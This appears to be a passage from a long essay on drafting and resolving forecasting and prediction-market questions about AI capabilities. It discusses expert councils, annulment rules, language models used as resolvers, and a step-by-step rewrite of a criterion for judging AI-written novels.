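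Metaculus applies a version of the compromise to sources. Unless the author stresses otherwise, a question is about the "true answer", not the behaviour of the source it names. A question on whether 2021 will be the hottest year according to NASA is about the temperature, while one on when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic is about the announcement. Under this policy, the North Korean missile contract would probably have resolved YES, even though the Department of Defense never confirmed the launch. The policy is harder to apply to AI questions. A resolver can correct a benchmark score if the maintainers make a mistake, but there may be no "true answer" to whether a model writes well apart from somebody's judgement.

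The compromise seems the best default for capability questions, provided the author publishes a sentence stating the question's intention before trading starts. Otherwise, the resolver may make up an intention afterward to suit the outcome.

### Staff and expert councils

Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to settle. That is enough time to look up a benchmark score, but not to read a novel. Question writers who rely on staff to settle their questions therefore have a reason to use published figures, which Metaculus also prefers on principle.

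*Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the observation that most vague questions on Metaculus need substantial editing before they open, and that many still resolve ambiguously. The detail added in editing also makes questions slower to write and harder to read.

Questions like the one about Othello require more expertise than a platform's staff may have. The Parallel project tried to supply it through the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, recruiting researchers with technical AI expertise who would volunteer their judgement to any forecasting project. They could rule on what would have happened if someone had tried. For Othello, they would consider whether they were more than 95% confident that a team using 2020 technology could have built the player. The question about the high-school mathematics exam uses the same 95% standard.

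The council could also compare results on different versions of a benchmark, define terms such as "hard-coded domain knowledge", or judge how plausible a line of research looked after three years. Parallel planned to accept any number of judges and pick some at random for each verdict, which would make them harder to lobby in advance.

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, gives a similar council many more jobs. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the list. The council would estimate, for example, how much computing power the largest training run had used and how much the Chinese government had spent on training AI. Another question measures efficiency by how many times the computing power needed to match a benchmark's best score from April 2023 has halved. If that score took C₁ in April 2023 and takes C₂ later, the number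 of halvings is log₂(C₁/C₂), so a fall to one eighth counts as three halvings. The council would give its best estimate of the average number of halvings across a database of benchmarks.

According to the list, its wording makes questions easier to resolve only if a council is willing to do the work, and measuring how much labour AI has automated might take a small research project. The list also includes a question about the risk of extinction or permanent takeover from a much larger training run, with the caveat that a council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters.

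It is unclear whether either council ever settled a question. Volunteers may no longer be available when a deadline ten years away arrives. Judging generated works would also take a lot of their time. If a novel takes five hours to read, three experts who each read 20 novels need 300 hours in total. Blind raters need less expertise, but five of them would still need 200 hours in total if each watched 20 two-hour films. Rating pictures was practical for Surge AI's raters because each picture took only moments to check.

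A larger panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If each judge has an independent 70% chance of ruling correctly, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five is right 84% of the time. But experts from one field may share a taste for experimental fiction or a low opinion of AI, in which case a fourth and fifth judge add little.

### Annulment and the Starbucks order

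Sometimes the best ruling is that a question has no fair answer. The 2025 Astral Codex Ten and Metaculus forecasting contest had 33 questions and more than 4,500 forecasters, according to *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* counts 32 yes-or-no questions with a definite outcome, so the question about Starbucks may have been the only one without a definite outcome.

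Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* was about placing such an order through any of several listed AI products by the end of 2025. It opened on January 10, 2025. Its 1,298 forecasters had a combined forecast of 75.1%, with a range of 60% to 90%. Metaculus could have kept the question open until December 31, but annulled it and gave January 30, 2025 as the resolution date.

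One plausible explanation is Operator, which OpenAI launched that same month. An agent that can use any website can presumably order coffee from one, even if neither company has arranged it. Someone who read the title literally might think the event had already happened, while someone who had imagined a Starbucks button inside ChatGPT would see no progress. It is also unclear what counts as an "order". Starbucks introduced a ChatGPT app in 2026 that helps customers choose a drink, but they can't complete the purchase in the chat, according to Fortune (2026). The author could have required that a customer receive the drink without leaving the AI interface, and stated whether a general web agent counted.

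A forecaster who had entered 75% would have gained about 58 points from a YES or lost 100 from a NO, before any averaging over time. The annulment left her score unchanged, whatever research she had done on AI agents. The same happened to the 31 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), a question about a threshold of computing power. Their forecast had reached 90%, but the outcome required an official judgement that the government might never make.

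Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argues that creators should often resolve an ambiguous outcome to a probability instead. If a creator decides that the event "counts as 75% YES", each YES share pays 75% of its full value. Suppose a trader thinks an AI film has a 20% chance of being clearly good enough, a 50% chance of being clearly too bad, and a 30% chance of being borderline. The fair price of a YES share depends on how the creator would resolve a borderline case.

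| Rule for borderline films | Fair price of a YES share | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve NO | 20% | 0.2 |
| Annul and return the stakes | 29% | 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) |
| Resolve to 75% | 42.5% | 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.75 |
| Resolve YES | 50% | 0.2 + 0.3 |

Resolving to a probability rewards traders who foresaw a borderline film, which seems fairer than annulling the question and returning their money. It also gives the resolver more discretion, because they must choose a figure, and traders can argue over whether it should be 60% or 75%. Annulment is better when the information is missing for a reason unrelated to the AI's ability, for example if the only testing organisation closes.

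The criteria should include the rule from the start, whatever it is. For example, Manifold's *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* (2025) depends on the opinion of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*. Under its criteria, it resolves N/A if his public comments conflict so much that his overall view is hard to determine.

### Language models as resolvers

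Some authors already consult language models. On the *AI 2027* market, the author asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini what "projected annual revenue for 2026" meant, and all three answers matched the author's reading. *AI predictions 2025 report card* has three AI assistants grade its author's forecasts. ChatGPT gave a forecast about Google's lead in AI video 8/10, but the instructions didn't define the scale, so the grade couldn't settle a bet.

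Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at FutureSearch tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, using language models both to write questions and to resolve them. They started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, with some company revenue forecasts. An agent with web search proposed up to seven questions for each text, which gave 14,073 drafts, and another agent added precise criteria. Other agents then rated each question's quality, its ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three were kept, and removing duplicates left 1,499, or about 11% of the drafts.

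Expert human forecasters rated 149 of the generated questions that had passed this strict filtering. They accepted about 75%, found 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The questions covered events between October and December 2025. In January 2026, three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro researched each answer, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 handled the 131 questions on which they disagreed. The system resolved 436 questions YES and 1,058 NO, and annulled five. An expert then resolved a random 100 by hand. The system had given the wrong answer to two of these and had failed to annul two of the three others that needed annulment.

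To estimate the rates for all the questions, Bosse and colleagues assumed beforehand that every rate was equally likely. In effect, this adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the sample:

annulments needed: (3 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%

resolver errors: (4 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 4.9%.

The resolver's accuracy is therefore about 95%, though the 95% interval for its error rate is 1.6% to 9.8%. The interval for the annulment rate is 1.1% to 8.4%. Bosse and colleagues compare their annulment rate of 3.9% with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their questions match or exceed human-written ones. The evidence that they exceed them is weak, because 8% lies within the interval. Their questions also ran for less than three months, while some on Metaculus run for years, which gives a source more time to disappear.

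A more serious weakness is that the resolver annuls too few questions. It annulled five of the 1,499, but if 3.9% needed annulment, the right number was about 58. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. One question was about whether the US transportation department would list certain grants on its website during a given period. Gemini answered from the current page because its last update fell within the period. Depending on its instructions, Opus either treated the answer as unverifiable or found archived copies of the page.

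Adding more copies of the same model wouldn't fix this, because they share the same tendency. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions gave different answers on 70 questions, while each differed from the third agent, which had different instructions, on about 100. An author who wants several models to vote should therefore use models from different companies and explicitly ask each one whether the criteria permit an answer.

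Automation saves a lot of work. The expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI assistance, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. But most of the questions were about regulation, government policy, economics, diplomacy and court cases, where an official document or a number usually exists. All three questions the expert annulled involved missing data. In one case the cause was a government shutdown, and the other two questions named sources that didn't publish the required information.

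A question about whether an AI's novels are good raises a different problem, because two careful experts can disagree about the same book. The 95% figure measures agreement with one expert on mostly factual matters, so it is weak evidence of how a model would judge fiction. Until someone tests models' judgments of fiction against those of a panel of human readers, a question author could have people judge quality and use a model to check the length of each novel, the date of each run and whether the developer reported every output.

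## Rewriting a loose criterion step by step

A typical first draft is "By the end of 2029 an AI will write good novels for most prompts," which leaves almost every choice to the resolver. The question writer can instead make those choices in advance, one at a time, and note which alternative each choice rules out.

### The intention and the prompts

The writer first states the intention in a sentence: "I want to know whether someone who asks an AI for a particular novel will usually get a publishable one without further work." Two existing questions start instead from something easy to look up. *Will an AI agent write a New York Times bestselling book*, which the AI agent Terminator2 created on Manifold, resolves YES if a book that credits an AI as its main author reaches any of the newspaper's bestseller lists by the end of 2028. Metaculus' *Will a book written by a language model make the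 NY Times* relies on the same newspaper. Bestseller lists are easy to check, but one famous book would settle the question, and good novels that sold badly would not count, however many there were.

The next step is to choose the prompts. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, released 10,272 writing prompts that a tester could use for free, but developers can train on them, and they are for stories rather than novels. The writer could instead ask keen novel readers to fill in a form with a genre, a setting, a main character, a central problem and an unusual detail. A novel stored in advance is unlikely to fit all five. Ten prompts from each of ten genres would give 100 in total.

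An outsider, here called the keeper, seals the prompts when the question opens and publishes a hash, a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered a prompt. The prompts must then stay secret for three years, but if they were written in 2030 instead, their author would know what the latest systems find difficult. The keeper can also publish ten extra prompts as samples, so that forecasters know what to expect.

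The system gets one attempt at each prompt, because under a best-of-ten rule somebody might have to read ten novels to find the good one. It may write and revise any number of drafts, as long as it selects the final text itself.

Read literally, "no human help" forbids even typing the prompt, so it is safer to list what people may do, which is to submit the prompt and start the system. The budget is $100 per novel, because a question without a limit could resolve YES for a system that hardly anyone can afford. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) puts the cost of generating 100,000 words of raw text at $3, so $100 would pay for about 33 drafts. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* recommends adjusting prices for inflation when a question runs for ten years or more, but unadjusted dollars are fine for a three-year question.

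### What counts as a good novel

Online ratings are a poor standard. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel, over an estimate that AI had generated about 78% of it. Digital Watch's *Will AI turn novel-writing into a collaborative process* notes that the book had four out of five stars on Amazon from hundreds of reviews. Those ratings come from people who chose to read that novel, so they are weak evidence of what the same system would write for other prompts.

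Another option is to test whether a reader mistakes the AI's work for a human's. Manifold's *When will I mistake an AI-generated short story for a story* requires only one mistake in five tries, so a system that fools the question's author 20% of the time has a 67% chance of passing. A test of this kind can also be too strict, because a novel can be recognisably artificial and still be good. *StoryScope* could tell AI stories from human ones by their narrative choices, even after editing had removed differences in style.

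Relying on critics to call a novel "good" makes the question depend on somebody saying particular words. Metaculus advises against such questions because people under pressure tend to choose vague words.

The remaining option is a blind comparison with published novels, but asking each reader to pick the better of an AI novel and a published one would require much more than "publishable" quality. An AI exactly as good as published authors would win half the time, so its chance of passing on at least 70 of 100 prompts would be less than 0.01%.

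Pfau's rule for philosophy works better here. A reader ranks the AI novel against three published ones and accepts it unless it comes last. If two of three readers must accept it, an AI as good as published authors passes on between 77% of prompts (if the readers agree completely about quality) and 84% (if their opinions are unrelated).

But under this rule, readers who ranked the books at random would also accept 84% of the AI's novels, so the question writer needs readers who tend to agree with each other. Chakrabarty and colleagues had people choose between short extracts by AI and by trained writers. Readers with a postgraduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human extracts when the AI had received only ordinary prompts, while college-educated general readers leaned towards the AI's. The trained readers also agreed with each other more about writing quality, scoring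 0.41 against the general readers' 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

The rewrite therefore uses trained readers. General readers would also be a reasonable choice, since they buy most novels, but they barely agree with one another, so three of them can't give a meaningful verdict on one book. The question writer should tell forecasters which group will judge, because the answer may depend on it.

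The published novels used for comparison should date from before AI could write passable prose, because a more recent novel might itself be AI-generated. *StoryScope* reports that a detection program flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated.

For originality, the rewrite combines the five-part prompts with a search for long matching passages. Requiring a "wholly original" novel would be simpler but would exclude ordinary genre fiction.

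### The pass mark, its errors and its cost

"Most" could mean 51 of 100, but then a system that fails on half of all prompts would pass 46% of the time. With a mark of 90, an AI as good as published authors would usually fail. A mark of 70 is a reasonable compromise. If *c* is the true coverage, the chance of YES is the sum, over *j* from 70 to 100, of

C(100, j) × c^j × (1 − c)^(100 − j).

| True coverage | YES with 70 of 100 prompts | YES with 14 of 20 prompts |
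|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 0.01% | 6% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 70% | 55% | 61% |
| 80% | 99.4% | 91% |

With 100 prompts, a system with 60% coverage passes about 2.5% of the time, and one with 80% coverage fails about 0.6% of the time. The actual error rates would be somewhat higher, because the formula treats the novels as independent. If each reader compares ten AI novels with the same three published ones, an unusually weak set of published novels helps all ten.

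Reading each of the 100 novels three times would take 2,400 hours, at eight hours per reading, including notes. Thirty readers would also each read three published novels, which adds 720 hours. At $20 an hour, the total of 3,120 hours would cost $62,400. The AI's novels could cost another $10,000.

The AI's novels alone would take 2,400 hours, which is 9,600 times the 15 minutes of staff time that Metaculus normally allows. Its staff could still settle this question if someone else ran the test and published the number of passes.

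Using 20 prompts would reduce the reading of AI novels to 480 hours, but a system with 60% coverage would pass a quarter of the time. Reading 300 extracts of 450 words instead would take about 11 hours at the same speed. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose that length partly because the models of the time couldn't keep a long narrative coherent. An extract test would leave out the main difficulty of writing a novel, and the question's title would have to refer to good pages instead of novels.

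### Settling the question

The keeper counts the passes and declares the result. Having the author do this would take less effort, but after waiting three years for the answer, the author probably has an opinion about what it should be. A platform's moderators could easily fail to reach an answer. When criteria are unclear and a market's creator has disappeared, three Manifold moderators review the market and cancel it unless they all agree on an interpretation. On Metaculus, staff would make the final declaration from the keeper's report.

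The rewritten criterion accepts only a complete report of the test as evidence, so a developer's sample isn't enough. For example, *They Took My Job* reprints a short story about AI and grief that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted to show what an unreleased model could do. Altman was impressed by it, but one story chosen by the company can't show how the model handles other prompts.

If nobody runs the test, resolving NO would be simple but misleading, since an AI might still have the ability. The rewritten criterion requires the keeper to generate all 100 novels in January 2030, which is the cheap part of the test. If the author can't pay the readers, another organisation can finish the test later with the same texts.

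That organisation must announce the test before it starts and publish the result, whatever it is. Otherwise a developer could have the novels read privately and publish only a pass. The question could then resolve YES or be void, but hardly ever NO, so forecasters should enter nearly 100% whatever they think of AI. For this reason, Metaculus warns against questions that have no clear way to resolve NO.

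The keeper can annul the question only if nobody finishes the test or the prompts leak. A broader clause, such as "if the result is unclear", would let the keeper annul it after an unwelcome result.

### The finished criteria

The title comes last because Metaculus wants it to be neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria. "Good novels for most prompts" overstates the quality required, since a novel only has to outrank the weakest of three published ones. It also understates the share of prompts, since "most" can mean just over half and the criteria require 70%.

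> **In a blind test, will a leading AI of late 2029 write publishable novels for at least 70 of 100 secret prompts?**
>
> This question is meant to establish whether someone who asks an AI for a particular novel will usually get a publishable one without further work. That intention matters only where the rules are unclear.
>
> The question resolves YES if at least 70 novels pass and NO if 69 or fewer do.
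>
> 1. The keeper, named in the fine print, holds 100 sealed prompts, ten in each of ten listed genres. Each gives a genre, a setting, a main character, a central problem and an unusual detail.
> 2. By January 15, 2030 (UTC), the keeper names one AI system that the public could use on December 31, 2029. It may combine several models.
> 3. By January 31, 2030, the keeper submits each prompt once. The first text counts, and it fails unless it has 80,000 to 120,000 words. The keeper may repeat a run only if it produces no text.
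> 4. Nobody may edit a text, choose between drafts or give further instructions. Each novel may cost at most $100 at public prices.
> 5. Thirty readers with postgraduate degrees in creative writing each rank 13 unlabelled novels: ten by the AI and three that large publishers released between 2010 and 2019. Three readers rank each AI novel.
> 6. After ranking, the readers see the prompts. A novel passes if at least two of its readers ranked it above at least one published novel and agree that it follows its prompt.
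> 7. A novel fails if it shares 40 consecutive words with an earlier work, apart from quotations and standard text, or if the keeper finds that it retells an earlier work that the prompt did not name.
> 8. The author pays for the readings and publishes every prompt, novel, ranking and bill by September 30, 2030. If the author does not, the first organisation to announce that it will finish the test may do so by March 31, 2031, and must publish the same material.
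> 9. The keeper annuls the question if nobody finishes the test by March 31, 2031, or if the prompts leak before the keeper names the system.
> 10. The author, the keeper and the readers may not trade.

On Metaculus, most of the numbered rules could go in the fine print. The writer should then give the draft to a few people who haven't seen it. If these readers spend their time arguing about what the question means, the criteria need more work. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* suggests this check for AI forecasters, but it also works for people.

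### Six cases under both wordings

| Case | First draft | Finished criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A store of copied novels | YES if the prompts are broad and nobody notices | NO, because few stored novels fit and the search finds copies |
| A human picks the best of several drafts | Unclear | The human's choices don't count, so the first texts decide |
| Good in only one genre | YES if most test prompts are in that genre | NO, with about ten passes |
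| Good, but unreleased | YES if the resolver believes the developer | Doesn't count, so a public system decides |
| A score of 69 | YES, because 69% is most | NO |
| Nobody runs the test | Depends on the resolver's impression | Annulled |

The unreleased system is the most debatable of these. Excluding it fits the question's intention, which is to track what people can get from an AI. Someone who wants early warning of what laboratories can do should instead include it and require that outsiders get access to test it.

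Any fixed mark will sometimes fail a system that is good enough to meet it. With a mark of 70, a system with a true coverage of 70% would score 69 or less about 45% of the time. The writer can avoid this by asking how many of the 100 novels will pass. Metaculus accepts questions with numerical answers, and a forecaster who expected about 70 would score almost as well on a result of 69 as on 70. On a site with only yes-or-no questions, the writer has to accept that luck will decide some results near the mark.

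### The case for short criteria

The finished version has ten rules, and many traders won't read them. In April 2026, Manifold's movie market, which has three loose sentences of criteria, had thousands of traders, while the market on mathematics textbooks, which has far more careful criteria, had only two traders. Scott Alexander's fame and the appeal of films must explain much of the gap, but long criteria surely put some people off.

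Each extra rule can also wrongly exclude a real success. If ten rules each have an independent 3% chance of doing so, there is a 26% chance that at least one will.

A commenter in *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* recalls that Kalshi's student-debt contract carefully defined broad debt relief but required it to come through a law or an executive order. The government used neither, so traders who had correctly expected debt relief lost money. The commenter argues that more precise criteria are more likely to depart from the question in the title.

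Defining a familiar word can have the same effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket question on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. The rules defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". American forces bombed the country and captured its president, but Polymarket resolved the question NO. *Mantic Monday* treats this as an honest ambiguity and doubts that any rules can cover every situation.

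These are good reasons to remove any rule the question doesn't need. Metaculus recommends deleting a complicating detail if it doesn't make the question more insightful. For example, the word limits in rule 3 could probably be looser, but the ban on choosing between drafts is necessary because the question would be about a different ability without it.

An author who writes many questions can also put the routine rules in a separate document. Mowshowitz does this in *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, which applies to all his markets, though a market's own description takes precedence if the two conflict. This lets individual questions stay short, but a newcomer may not know the house rules exist.

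### Publishing a strict and a lenient version together

An author can publish both a short, lenient version of a question and a careful, strict one. The lenient version might read: "By the end of 2029, will an AI be able to write a publishable novel from a prompt? In January 2030 I will ask a leading public AI for five novels in different genres and read them. I will resolve YES if I think at least one is as good as a typical published novel, or if the strict version resolves YES."

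This takes one person about 40 hours, so it is likely to happen even if nobody pays for the large test. Manifold's *AI generated philosophy book worth reading by the end of 2030* uses a similar method. Its creator promises that in December 2030 they will ask the best reasonably priced AI for two books, read them, and check whether they are accurate and interesting.

Because of its last clause, the lenient version resolves YES whenever the strict one does. The gap between the two prices therefore estimates the chance that AI will meet only the lower standard, as with the markets on high-quality and low-quality movies. The estimate is slightly off if the large test is more likely to happen when AI is good, because traders on the strict version get their stakes back if the test doesn't happen.

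Separate authors have unintentionally produced something like this on Manifold. In April 2026, traders there gave AI a 76% chance of writing a "passable" novel before 2028 and a 49% chance of being able to write a "high-quality" one from a prompt in 2028. The prices are hard to compare because the questions have different deadlines and creators. An author who writes both versions can use the same dates and state the difference in the titles.

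The strict and lenient pair suits Manifold better than Metaculus, where authors can't resolve public questions. Metaculus also discourages making one question depend on another, since readers may miss rules that appear only in the linked question. On Metaculus, an author would have to name an outside judge for the lenient version and copy the strict version's rules into it in full.

### Clarifying a question that people are already trading on

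Even ten rules leave gaps, and somebody will find one after trading starts. If a trader asks whether the $100 limit includes a monthly subscription, the author can answer that the keeper will divide the fee among the novels. That fills a gap and hardly affects anyone's forecast. Raising the limit to $1,000 would change the question, even if the author called it a clarification.

Metaculus is most willing to clarify an open question soon after it opens, when its criteria are contradictory, or when the added detail would not substantially change its meaning. If a clarification would be unfair to people who have already forecast, Metaculus may have to void the question instead.

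Exchanges also add notes to live markets. Polymarket may publish "Additional context" in rare, unforeseen cases, according to its *How are markets clarified*. Kalshi adds notes when traders are confused, but its *Additional Details* says Kalshi has no obligation to do so.

Some of these notes only confirm the natural reading. The Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions* describes a market on what Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, would say at a press conference. One answer was "Step/Stepping Down", and Polymarket explained that "step" alone would not count. A note on a possible trade deal between the United States and China broadened the criterion. According to the Polymarket Guide, Polymarket announced that it would count as a deal if both countries lowered their tariffs. Anyone who had bet against a signed agreement was then betting against a much more likely event.

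An author can test a proposed clarification by listing the ways a careful trader could have read the criterion beforehand. If the clarification rules out any of them, it moves money between traders, even if it is sensible. In the movie example, the undecided trader's fair price would change from 32.5% to either 60% or 5%.

When such a choice is unavoidable, the procedure matters. A trader pointed out that Pfau could favour the AI by choosing dull encyclopedia entries for the judges, and suggested that each judge choose the entries for the next judge. Pfau agreed, gave people a chance to object and then changed the text. He later promised to stop trading before the test began, posted his instructions for the judges and asked for comments on them.

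An author should do the same, and also leave the original wording visible, date the addition, and give an example of a case it settles. Authors should avoid trading on the question between noticing the gap and publishing the addition. If no addition can fix the wording without changing the bet, the author should leave the old question alone and open a new one with a different title.
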